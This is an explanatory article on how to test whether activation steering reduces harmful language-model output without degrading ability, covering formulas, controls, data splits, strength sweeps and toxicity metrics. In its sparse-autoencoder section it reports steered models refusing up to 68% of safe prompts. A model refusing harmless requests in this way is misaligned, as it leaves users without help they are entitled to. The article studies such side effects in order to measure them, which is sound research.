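# Does activation steering make a language model safer without making it worse? How to measure it, and how measurements mislead

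## What does activation steering do, and what must be shown before it counts as a safety gain?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes text. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Steering usually means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one point in the computation. Researchers have used it to change the sentiment of a model's text, to make a model refuse more or fewer requests, and to make it flatter its users less.

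Activation steering takes little compute, which is much of its appeal for safety work. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made a steering vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, and concluded that steering "minimally reduces capabilities". Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, had already used a simpler version to lower toxicity scores, among other things, and also reported that it preserved performance on unrelated tasks. Both groups claimed that steering changes the target behaviour and leaves the rest of the model about as good as it was.

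### What the formula does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists it receives and adds the result to them. This running total is called the residual stream. The model uses the total after the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Llama 2 7B Chat, a common test model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token, so each list can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

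Steering intervenes partway up the stack:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector (a list of the same length) and α is the steering strength. The layers above receive h′ instead of h and run as usual. Setting α to zero gives the unsteered model, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, note that strong steering can make the text incoherent, while weak steering may have no effect.

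The value of α means little by itself, because two studies that both report α = 2 may have steered their models quite differently. Activations differ in size between layers and between models, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) also reports the length of αv as a fraction of the typical length of h. Studies also steer different tokens. Panickssery's group adds the vector only after the user's prompt, whereas Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add it at every token of the prompt and answer.

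### A vector in two dimensions

Suppose the activation at one layer were a list of only two numbers. Someone runs three toxic texts and three neutral ones through the model and records the activation at that layer for each text.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | (3, 3) | (5, 2) | (4, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Neutral | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |

Subtracting the neutral mean from the toxic mean gives the difference-in-means vector v = (2, 1). Suppose a new toxic text has its activation at (5, 3). Adding αv with α = −1 moves the activation to (3, 2), among the neutral texts. With α = +1, the same vector moves it to (7, 4) and makes the model more toxic.

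Any two texts differ in many ways besides toxicity. Averaging over enough examples should cancel the accidental differences, but it will not cancel systematic ones. If all the toxic examples came from message boards and all the neutral ones from an encyclopaedia, v would also encode informality. Panickssery's group therefore uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for one answer letter.

Steering also moves the activations of texts that were never toxic. With α = −1, an activation at the neutral mean moves from (2, 2) to (0, 1), where none of the six texts lay. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a consistent result by Im and Li, who found that difference in means is the best way to find a vector that moves negative examples to the positive ones, but that applying this vector to examples that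 are already positive reduces performance a lot.

### The main variants

*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) splits a steering method into three choices: how to generate candidate directions, how to select one, and how to apply it. Most of the named methods change only one or two of these.

Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery's group, is the example above done with hundreds of paired prompts. Removing a direction means deleting whatever part of the activation lies along v, by the formula

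h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

so that the size of the change depends on the input. In the two-dimensional example an activation at (1, −2) has no component along v, and removal leaves it where it was. The neutral mean does have one: (2, 2) moves to (−0.4, 0.8), which is further than the simple subtraction took it. Removal doesn't turn toxic activations into neutral ones; it flattens both to zero along that line.

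Sparse-autoencoder methods get their directions from a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few "features" out of many thousands. The researcher looks for a feature connected with, say, refusal and turns it up. For learned vectors, an optimiser keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts v until the steered model produces the desired outputs.

Conditional steering acts only on some inputs. Lee and colleagues use a second vector as a detector and add v only when the activation is similar enough to it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) lists several successors, including AdaSteer, which varies the strength with the input, and AlphaSteer, which learns a change under a mathematical constraint meant to spare harmless requests. The "activation capping" in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) intervenes only when an activation leaves its normal range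 along one direction. It cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in the paper's tests.

### Four measures

To test the claim one needs numbers for harm and numbers for ability, and four kinds recur throughout this literature.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it) )

and a perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Lower is better. Researchers use it in two ways that are easy to confuse. The steered model's own perplexity on ordinary text shows whether steering has damaged its predictions. A different model's perplexity on the steered model's output serves as a rough score for fluency. Turner and colleagues do both.

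Multiple-choice benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning with questions that have a fixed right answer. The most common is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which covers 57 subjects across science, technology, the humanities and social science. It normally offers four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, cut the options to two and report the average probability the model assigns to the right answer, so guessing scores 0.5 in their version.

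An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. Panickssery's group had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 on how much they showed the target behaviour. They warn that these scores shift with the wording of the instructions and that the judge has its own biases, so they checked a sample by hand.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. Often another LLM judges which answers are harmful, as in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

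### The claim, and the evidence each half needs

The claim under test is this. With steering on, harmful output falls. And ability falls by no more than a stated amount.

Raj gives the exact version. Take a 95% confidence interval for each change, meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, and look at its lower end. The steering passes if

- the lower end for the gain in the target behaviour is above zero, and
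- the lower end for the change in accuracy is no worse than −ε on every benchmark chosen for protection.

Raj tries ε at one, three and five percentage points. Medical statisticians call such a figure a non-inferiority margin: the largest loss, fixed in advance, that will still count as no meaningful degradation. (Raj steers seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in both directions, so "gain" there means movement the intended way and not always less harm.)

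The first condition requires evidence of a difference, while the second requires evidence that any loss of ability is smaller than a set margin. Failing to find a significant drop is not enough to meet the second. Suppose the margin is three points and a steered model scores two points lower on some benchmark, with a confidence interval from −5 to +1. The drop is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes losses of up to five points, so the claim of preserved ability fails. If the interval instead ran from −1.5 to −0.5, the drop would be significant, but the model would pass because every loss in the interval is smaller than three points.

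A small, noisy test makes it harder to show that harm fell, as it should, but it also makes it easier to report no significant loss of ability. Treating a non-significant drop in ability as proof of safety therefore rewards researchers for collecting less data.

Panickssery's group tested Llama 2 13B Chat on ten MMLU questions from each of the 57 subjects and wrote that the intervention "does not significantly affect MMLU performance", with some variation. The unsteered model put an average probability of 0.63 on the right answer, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. Steering in the directions a safety team would want gave lower scores than steering the opposite way: 0.57 for less hallucination, 0.58 for less sycophancy and 0.59 for more refusal, compared with 0.64 for each opposite. With 570 questions and no stated margin, these figures can't settle whether the safer settings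 reduce MMLU performance, or show that any reduction is negligible.

Raj's own results suggest that claims tend to fail on the second half. The study covers four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, seven behaviours and two directions, making 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the best strength on one set of data, then tested that same strength on fresh data.

| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable strength | Behaviour held up | Ability held up | Both |
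|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 |

At the strict margin, steering almost always still worked on the new data, but in most cases the results no longer showed that ability was preserved. Raj rightly cautions that some of these failures may come from wide confidence intervals rather than real damage, so they don't prove that ability was lost.

"Ability" in this claim also refers only to particular abilities. Raj protected scores on MMLU and two other benchmarks, one of school science questions and one of everyday common sense. Under the settings chosen within the three-point margin, scores on grade-school mathematics problems, which were not used in the selection, fell by about ten points on average. However, the mathematics test had only 64 questions, and most of the individual losses were too uncertain to confirm.

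### Why the halves are linked

Activation steering makes it hard to reduce harm first and deal with ability later, because it affects both harmful and ordinary requests. In h′ = h + αv, the added term αv does not depend on h, so steering adds the same vector whether the user asks for a bomb recipe or for help with a spreadsheet. Ability would be unaffected if the later layers made no use of the direction v on ordinary inputs. The difference-in-means method does not ensure this, because it only compares toxic texts with neutral ones and does not check whether the model also uses v for tasks such as algebra.

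*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) shows how strong the link can be. The researchers found a feature connected with refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and held it at a fixed high value. This sets the feature's value instead of adding to it, but like adding, it is applied to every input, whether safe or unsafe. The refusal figures below are for WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. The attack success rate is an average over five topics in multi-turn conversations.

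| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Attack success rate | Safe prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% |

Taken alone, the first two columns of results suggest a large safety gain. The third shows over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, some of which was predictable from the choice of feature. The fall in MMLU is more surprising because refusals do not explain it. The model answered all the benchmark questions, but at the higher setting it got most of them wrong, scoring not far above chance. O'Brien's group take this as a sign that features for refusal may be entangled with general ability.

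Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and found that among those with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the target behaviour increased. Both halves must therefore hold at the same strength, at the same layer and on the same tokens. If toxicity is measured at one α and MMLU at a weaker one, the scores come from two different models, and neither model has been shown to meet both requirements.

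Conditional steering is an attempt to cut the link at its source. Lee and colleagues put a switch in front of the added term:

h′ = h + f · αv

where f is 1 if the activation matches the detector and 0 if it does not. When f stays at 0 the user gets exactly the unsteered model, with all its abilities. The risk then moves to the switch. In their design, once the condition is met during a conversation the model adds the vector at every later step, so a harmless question that trips the detector gets a fully steered answer. For these methods the second half of the claim depends heavily on how often that happens.

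## How should a before-and-after comparison be set up?

In a before-and-after comparison, the steered and unsteered models receive the same prompts and their answers are compared. Steering should be the only difference between the two runs. The evaluator must also choose the prompts, measures, layer and steering strength, and any choice made after seeing results may be biased towards making steering look better. The evaluator should therefore make these choices in a fixed order and leave the final test data untouched until the end.

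### Fix the claim

The researcher starts by writing down the model, the target behaviour, how to measure it, which abilities to protect and the non-inferiority margin.

Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, because two reasonable measures can give different results. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered models away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Some of their vectors represented roles such as Skeptic and Judge. They scored each vector by how far it lowered the log of the ratio between the probability of the agreeing answer and that of the other answer, and also by how much less often the model preferred the agreeing answer. On Qwen 3 32B, the Skeptic and Judge vectors lowered the log ratio by similar amounts, 1.82 and 1.70. But Skeptic cut the rate of agreement by 18.1 percentage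 points and Judge by only 4.4, so someone who chose the measure afterwards could call Judge either a strong intervention or a weak one.

The claim should also name the answer format. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more corrigible, meaning more willing to let people change it. They asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. The steered model chose yes when given two lettered options, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without authorisation. A claim about a chatbot therefore needs a test with open-ended answers.

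### Split the data three ways

The comparison needs three separate sets of prompts: one to build the vector, one to choose the layer and strength, and one only for the final test. For refusal, Raj used 275 examples to build the vector, 92 to choose the settings and 91 to test them. Ability benchmarks need only two sets because they aren't used to build the vector. Raj used 1,500 MMLU questions for selection and another 1,500 for the final test. Raj froze the layer and strength after selection and did not change them after a failed test. If a researcher adjusts the strength after seeing the test result, the test set becomes part of the selection data, and the claim needs a new test set.

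Near-duplicate questions must stay on the same side of the split. Kelkar's group showed each question twice, once with the answers in each order, and kept the two versions together. Some test questions still leaked into the choice of steering strength. The group repeated the split with several random seeds and used the strength that won most often, so a question held out in one split could help choose the strength in another. By their own reconstruction, this happened to 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions in each run. They have not measured how much it affected the results.

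### Run both models on the same prompts

Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison a paired one, which is more precise than giving each model its own sample. Suppose 200 prompts draw 40 harmful answers from the unsteered model and 25 from the steered one:

| | Steered answer harmful | Steered answer harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered answer harmful | 20 | 20 |
| Unsteered answer harmless | 5 | 155 |

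The rate of harmful answers falls by 7.5 percentage points. The usual approximation for paired data gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7 to 12.3 points. If the same totals had come from two separate samples of 200 prompts each, the interval would be 0.3 to 14.7. Pairing narrows the interval because some prompts are much more likely than others to draw a harmful answer, and comparing the two models on the same prompts removes that variation. The table also shows that five prompts drew a harmful answer only from the steered model, which can't be seen from the totals.

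The steered and unsteered runs should also use the same system prompt, chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's) and decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. Ong and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the picks are, to 0.8 for every run and capped every answer at 4,096 tokens. Multiple-choice tests should show each question with the answers in both orders, so that a preference for one position doesn't distort the result. In Kelkar's test, Gemma 2 27B chose option A 93% of the time. If the agreeing answer had usually come first, a vector that only weakened the model's preference for A could have appeared to reduce sycophancy.

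When a model samples its answers at random, a single run may mislead. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards short-term thinking and asked whether it would take a new car now or wait a year for a better one. It chose to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But at the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another random seed could easily have given the opposite answer. To reduce this noise, Ong's group sampled four answers per prompt at each steering strength. Extra answers make the result for each prompt less noisy but don't add prompts, so the analysis should first average the answers within each prompt and then treat the prompt as the unit of analysis.

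### What each comparison rules out

The unsteered model's scores show which tendencies were there before steering. In one test by Pres and colleagues, the unsteered model already favoured truthful continuations over false ones. A report that gave only the steered model's scores would have made it look as if the vector had produced this preference, which came from ordinary training.

A fall in harm from that baseline doesn't show that the vector's direction mattered, since any large enough disturbance might have done the same. The random-direction control tests this. Kelkar's group drew ten random vectors and applied them at the same strength as the vectors under test. On Gemma, the sycophancy vector built by contrastive activation addition lowered the log ratio by 0.88, and the random vectors lowered it by 0.22 on average. On Qwen, the figures were 1.97 and 1.10. The random vectors therefore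 had more than half the effect of the sycophancy vector on Qwen, and Kelkar's group concede that part of the effect there may have little to do with the direction.

The control needs more than one random vector, because their effects vary widely. At the strength used for the role vectors on Qwen, the random vectors lowered the log ratio by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91, so a single draw could show a large drop or none. The random vectors must also be applied at the same strength as the vector being tested. In a small test of factual answers, Kelkar's group ran a random vector on Qwen at ten times the role vectors' strength, and the model produced repetitive nonsense on all 16 questions. Almost any steering would look mild by comparison, and the group says plainly that this wasn't a matched control.

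The effect of random vectors varies a great deal between set-ups. In a small check by Ong's group, a random direction moved an LLM judge's scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. But random directions can also raise compliance with harmful requests, so a control run on one model can't replace a control on another.

Two vectors of equal length may also disturb the model by different amounts, because the later layers are more sensitive in some directions than in others. Raj therefore added a control direction that shifts the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the steering vector does, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The learned vectors did substantially better than this control, and better than random vectors of equal length.

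Shuffling the labels gives a stricter test of the data. The researcher pools the toxic and neutral examples, divides them at random into two groups, and computes a difference-in-means vector. Yang and colleagues use this as their random control. In the two-dimensional example from the last section, one such shuffle puts (3, 3), (1, 2) and (4, 4) in one group and (5, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3) in the other. The difference between the means is then about (−0.67, 1), whereas the true labels gave (2, 1). The shuffled vector reflects how the same texts vary, but it has no systematic link with toxicity. It is also about half as long as the real vector, so the researcher scales it to the same length for a fair comparison. If it then reduces harm as much as the real vector, the labels contributed nothing to the reduction.

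Passing these controls supports the claim that the vector does more than a random push would. It doesn't show that the vector is the only direction for toxicity, or that steering has located and removed the source of the behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that vectors altered at right angles to the original worked nearly as well across several models and traits. The role vectors in Kelkar's study were almost perpendicular to the purpose-built sycophancy vector, yet the three main ones achieved on average 68% of its effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen.

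### Was steering needed at all?

A prompting baseline gives the unsteered model a written instruction to behave as desired. If the instruction works as well as steering, the experiment gives no reason to steer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, giving each answer a combined score from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, whether it addressed the request and how fluent it was. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning.

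Newer methods have closed that gap. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained interventions to imitate what a prompt does to the activations, with a different strength at each token. On layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models they report these scores:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's best method | 0.871 | 1.120 |

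The simple vector that most safety studies use performs far worse than prompting on AxBench. But AxBench mostly tests whether a method can put a concept into an answer, so its ranking may not apply to preventing harmful answers.

The prompt should be tuned as thoroughly as the vector, on the same selection data. A hasty one-line instruction is a weak baseline, and Yang's group test both a fixed template and an instruction that an LLM writes for each target. It also helps to test steering combined with prompting, since most deployed models have a system prompt. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of formatting instructions on Phi-3 Mini, prompting alone achieved 72.5% compliance. Adding one of their single-layer methods raised this to 89.8%, while coherence fell from 84.6 to 82.2 out of 100.

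Light fine-tuning on the same examples addresses a related objection, that any method using them would have helped. The usual choice is LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Wu and colleagues gave their methods 144 examples per concept, half of which showed the concept. On the 2B model, LoRA scored 0.641, well above difference in means. A researcher who has collected hundreds of labelled pairs for a steering vector has enough data to try LoRA too.

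### Choose prompts that can show a change

If a model is seldom harmful before steering, there is almost no harm for steering to reduce. If it gives 3 harmful answers to 300 prompts, even perfect steering can remove only those three. If steering did nothing and three answers happened to change, all three would change for the better one time in eight. It would also be hard to recognize a vector that worked badly, because one that stopped half of all harmful answers would remove one or two of the three. A high starting rate makes increases hard to measure. Qwen agreed with the user on 84% of questions before steering, which left little room to test whether other vectors made it more sycophantic.

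The comparison should include prompts that do draw out the behaviour. Ong and colleagues used six sets of prompts, ranging from ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight" to borderline ones, such as a question about how credential-stuffing attacks work from a user who claims to be doing an authorised security test. They took 16 evenly spaced prompts from each set and fixed them before generating any answers, so that they could not hand-pick prompts on which the vector worked well.

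Pres and colleagues also score separately the quarter, half and three-quarters of cases on which the unsteered model shows the weakest preference for the desired answer. These cases have the most room for improvement, but when answers are sampled, selecting them this way can show an improvement even if steering has no effect. For example, if each of 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of drawing a harmful answer, one run of the unsteered model will produce about 100 harmful answers. A second run of the same unsteered model on just those prompts will produce only about 10. If the second run had used a steering vector that did nothing, the researcher would have reported a 90% fall in harm. Picking the prompts with one set of runs and then measuring both models on fresh runs avoids this error.

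A test made only of hard prompts exaggerates how much a typical user would gain. It also gives little evidence of how steering affects responses to the harmless requests that make up most traffic. The simplest solution is to report two results, one for the hard prompts and one for a plain sample of expected use. A researcher who knows how common each kind of prompt is can combine the results in a weighted average. Halving harm on requests that make up 2% of traffic may be well worth doing, but it halves harm per conversation only if nearly all the harm comes from those requests.

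### Sweep the strength

A comparison should sweep the steering strength, α, over a series of runs from zero up to the point where the text breaks down. Raj tried nine values from −2 to 2. Copying a value from another paper isn't enough, because suitable values differ between models. Kelkar's group used 2,000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen because Qwen's activations are much smaller. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) defines α as a fraction of the current activation's length and sweeps it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This makes the size of the push comparable across layers and models, but not its effect. Ong's group also scaled their strengths to the model, and the largest usable values still ranged from 0.008 to 0.06 on one Gemma model and from 0.3 to 0.8 on Qwen. Some methods have no such strength setting, because they rotate the activation or blend it with another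 one.

The results should go on a plot of harm against ability, with one point for each steering strength. The numbers below are invented, but they show the pattern to look for.

| α | Harmful answers | Benchmark accuracy | Answers stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 70% | 0% |
| 1 | 31% | 70% | 0% |
| 2 | 22% | 68% | 1% |
| 3 | 15% | 63% | 5% |
| 4 | 4% | 38% | 60% |

On harm alone, α = 4 scores best by a wide margin, because a model that repeats one phrase forever gives no bomb-making instructions. Multiple-choice tests also hide this kind of failure. A broken model choosing between two answers at random would agree with the user half the time. From Qwen's starting point of 84%, that would count as a 34-point cut in sycophancy, which is more than any vector achieved in the main results of Kelkar's study. The study flags a vector as degraded when its score collapses towards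 50% and its log ratio approaches that of the random vectors.

The sweep therefore needs a numerical test for broken text. Ong's group accept a strength only if, for every sampled answer, perplexity under the unsteered model rises by no more than 20% and the ratio of unique content stays at 0.3 or above. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a simpler rule, which starts at a strength of 15 for each validation prompt and goes down by one until the output stops repeating. It then uses the average of these limits on the test set. Some prompts will have limits below the average, and on those the model may still repeat itself.

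The researcher picks the strength below the breaking point that reduces harm the most while keeping the loss of ability within the margin. With a three-point margin, that would be α = 2 in the invented table, provided the confidence interval for the loss also stays within the margin.

### Why one strength says little about another

Stronger steering can reduce the target behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, pirate talk, deception and imitations of Marie Curie. They tested strengths from 1 to 20 and used GPT-4.1 to score the answers. The target trait generally increased at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout, approaching zero at the highest strengths. A minority of behaviours, mainly those involving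 formatting, kept increasing as steering got stronger.

The peak was hard to predict. Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between a vector's positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with its success (−0.045). The amount of data mattered more. In the plotted example, a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples tolerated stronger steering. The study's evidence for the rise and fall is firmer than its evidence about which kinds of behaviour steer best. It reports that personality traits peaked lower than personas such as pirates in the sweep, but in its comparison with prompting, personality traits scored 90.8 and personas 67.1.

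Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why such a peak is to be expected. In their simplified model, steering acts just before the output. Adding αv multiplies the probability of each token by e^(αm), where m measures how strongly the vector favours that token, and the model then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose a model can begin its reply with one of three words, and a refusal vector favours them with m = 2, 1 and 0:

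| α | "Sorry" (m = 2) | "However" (m = 1) | "Sure" (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| 6 | 95% | 4% | under 1% |

The probability of "However" rises and then falls, although the vector boosts it more than "Sure" at every strength. A token gains probability only while its m is above the average for the currently likely tokens, and stronger steering raises that average. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token follows this pattern in their model, and found similar curves in experiments on eleven language models. At high strengths, one or a few tokens take nearly all the probability, which fits the repetitive text researchers see. The peak also comes at a different α for each prompt, so any single strength is a compromise.

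*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) reports a more drastic result. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, without producing the other three behaviours. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated one. Hewitt argues against the assumption that a direction stands for one concept and that moving further along it only adds more of that concept.

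Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary difference-in-means vector would. Hewitt replies that such averages are no more natural than trained vectors. Ong's group found that their judge's scores followed nearly a straight line as α changed within the range where text stayed intact, so estimating between two tested strengths seems fairly safe. But Hewitt's result means we can't assume that a vector found harmless at α = 1 will just have a stronger version of the same effect at α = 3. Two vectors that each passed alone also need to be tested together.

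### Compare methods at equal effect

The same α can have a stronger effect in one method than in another, so it is better to compare methods at the strengths where each cuts harm by the same amount, say from 40% to 20%. Researchers can find those strengths from the sweep and then compare how much ability the model loses with each method. If a method's text breaks down before harm falls to 20%, that is also worth reporting.

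Heyman and Vandeputte instead hold quality equal and compare the effect. For each method, they find the steering strengths that put coherence just above and just below a chosen level, then interpolate. They steer towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table gives the average trait score for three ways of building a constant single-layer vector for Qwen2.5-7B.

| How they built the vector | At coherence 80 | At the coherence of prompting |
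|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Trained to make the desired text likely | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| Trained to imitate a prompt's effect on activations | 71.6 | 48.8 |

Difference in means ranks first at coherence 80 and last, by a wide margin, at the other level, so a paper that compared the three methods at only one level could have reported either result. Matching on the coherence of prompting also makes it easy to include the prompting baseline, which usually has no strength to adjust.

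### Choosing the strength on the test set

Kelkar's group remark that picking the steering strength α on the test data "would inflate the results". Every measured effect is partly luck, and the best of several measurements tends to be a lucky one. Suppose eight strengths all cut harm by exactly 10 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the eight will show a cut of about 14 points on average. Real measurements at neighbouring strengths share the same prompts, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but it still favours the method. The inflation is greatest for methods with the most settings to try. A steering method tested at 30 layers and nine strengths gives 270 results to choose from, while a fixed prompt gives one.

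Splitting the data removes this bias even when the sets are tiny. Wu and colleagues had only ten instructions per concept, so they chose the strength on five and scored it on the other five. A strength chosen on five instructions will often be a poor one, so this approach can understate how well the method could perform, but it can't overstate it. For some later tests, Yang's group chose one strength per method on their full English evaluation set, and they acknowledge that this may have made the results somewhat optimistic.

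In Raj's results, the gains in the target behaviour held up well on fresh data, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between effects on the selection data and effects on the fresh data. Ability held up much less well. At the one-point margin, only 37.5% of the chosen nonzero strengths passed the tests of both gain and ability on fresh data. Selection probably explains part of that difference. Raj's rule takes the strength with the largest gain among those that pass the ability check, so a strength slightly above the true limit can still be chosen if its benchmark scores happen to be high, and its loss of ability then shows up on new questions.

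## How can a fall in harmful output be measured, and how do the measures mislead?

Even a well-designed comparison needs a way to score harm. Many studies measure toxic language because it is easy to score. The model continues the beginnings of some sentences, and a classifier (a program trained to sort text) rates each continuation. For dangerous requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, the rudeness of the answer doesn't matter, so researchers usually have an LLM judge read the answers. Both kinds of score can fall even when the model has become no safer.

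### The standard toxicity test

For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used the first half of each as a prompt. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they took equal numbers from each quarter of the toxicity scale. The model being tested continues each prompt 25 times, writing at most 20 tokens each time.

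They scored everything with Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw trained it on online comments, and defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Perspective scores each text from 0 to 1, and researchers usually call a text toxic if it scores above 0.5. By that standard, GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the others.

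The score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how toxic the text is. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a text scoring 0.7 isn't necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.5. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity also leaves out much of what safety teams worry about. For example, polite, accurate instructions for making nerve gas would probably get a low score.

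### Mean, maximum and share

Researchers summarise these scores in several ways, and the choice can decide whether steering appears to work. Suppose a model continues one prompt five times, with these invented scores:

| | Five scores | Mean | Highest | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.55, 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 40% |
| Vector A | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.52, 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 40% |
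| Vector B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.48, 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 20% |
| Vector C | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% |

Vector A lowers the mean score by a quarter, mostly by making mild text milder, and both toxic continuations remain. Vector B halves the toxic share by lowering one continuation's score from 0.55 to 0.48, a change a reader might not notice. Vector C removes every toxic continuation but leaves the mean unchanged.

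Gehman and colleagues report two measures: expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest of the 25 scores averaged over prompts, and toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts that draw at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Even when steering works well, toxicity probability can fall by a smaller proportion than the rate of toxic continuations. If each continuation has a 10% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is 1 − 0.9^25, or 93%. Halving the rate to 5% lowers that chance only to 72%. At lower rates, the two fall more nearly in proportion. Halving the rate from 2% to 1% lowers the chance from 40% to 22%.

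Worst-case figures also depend on the number of samples, because more samples give more chances of a bad output. Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, a slow early method that, like steering, alters activations during a run. PPLM came out as the least toxic method on toxic prompts. If they took its maximum over 10 samples and the other methods' maximums over 25, part of that lead came from the smaller sample.

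### The 2023 activation-addition experiment

Turner and colleagues ran this test on activation addition, in which the steering vector is the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They drew 1,000 prompts at random, repeated the draw five times, and scored the continuations with Perspective. They also report disfluency, which is another model's perplexity on the text, and relevance, which is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the continuation. A later version of the paper gives these figures:

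| | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B, unsteered | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| OPT 6.7B, steered | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
| Llama 3 8B, steered | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

On OPT, an older Meta model, toxicity fell by 16%, while disfluency rose by 55% and relevance fell by 11%. On Llama 3, toxicity fell by 5%, and disfluency and relevance worsened by 6 to 7%.

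The loss of relevance makes the experiment weak evidence about why the toxicity score fell. About a fifth of the RealToxicityPrompts sentences are themselves toxic, so text that strays from their subject will tend to be milder even if steering has no specific effect on toxicity.

Turner and colleagues also report that steered OPT's output was 8% less toxic than the next-best method's. But they took the scores for that method and the baselines from an earlier paper instead of scoring the texts again. Perspective doesn't always give the same text the same score, so the comparison is unreliable.

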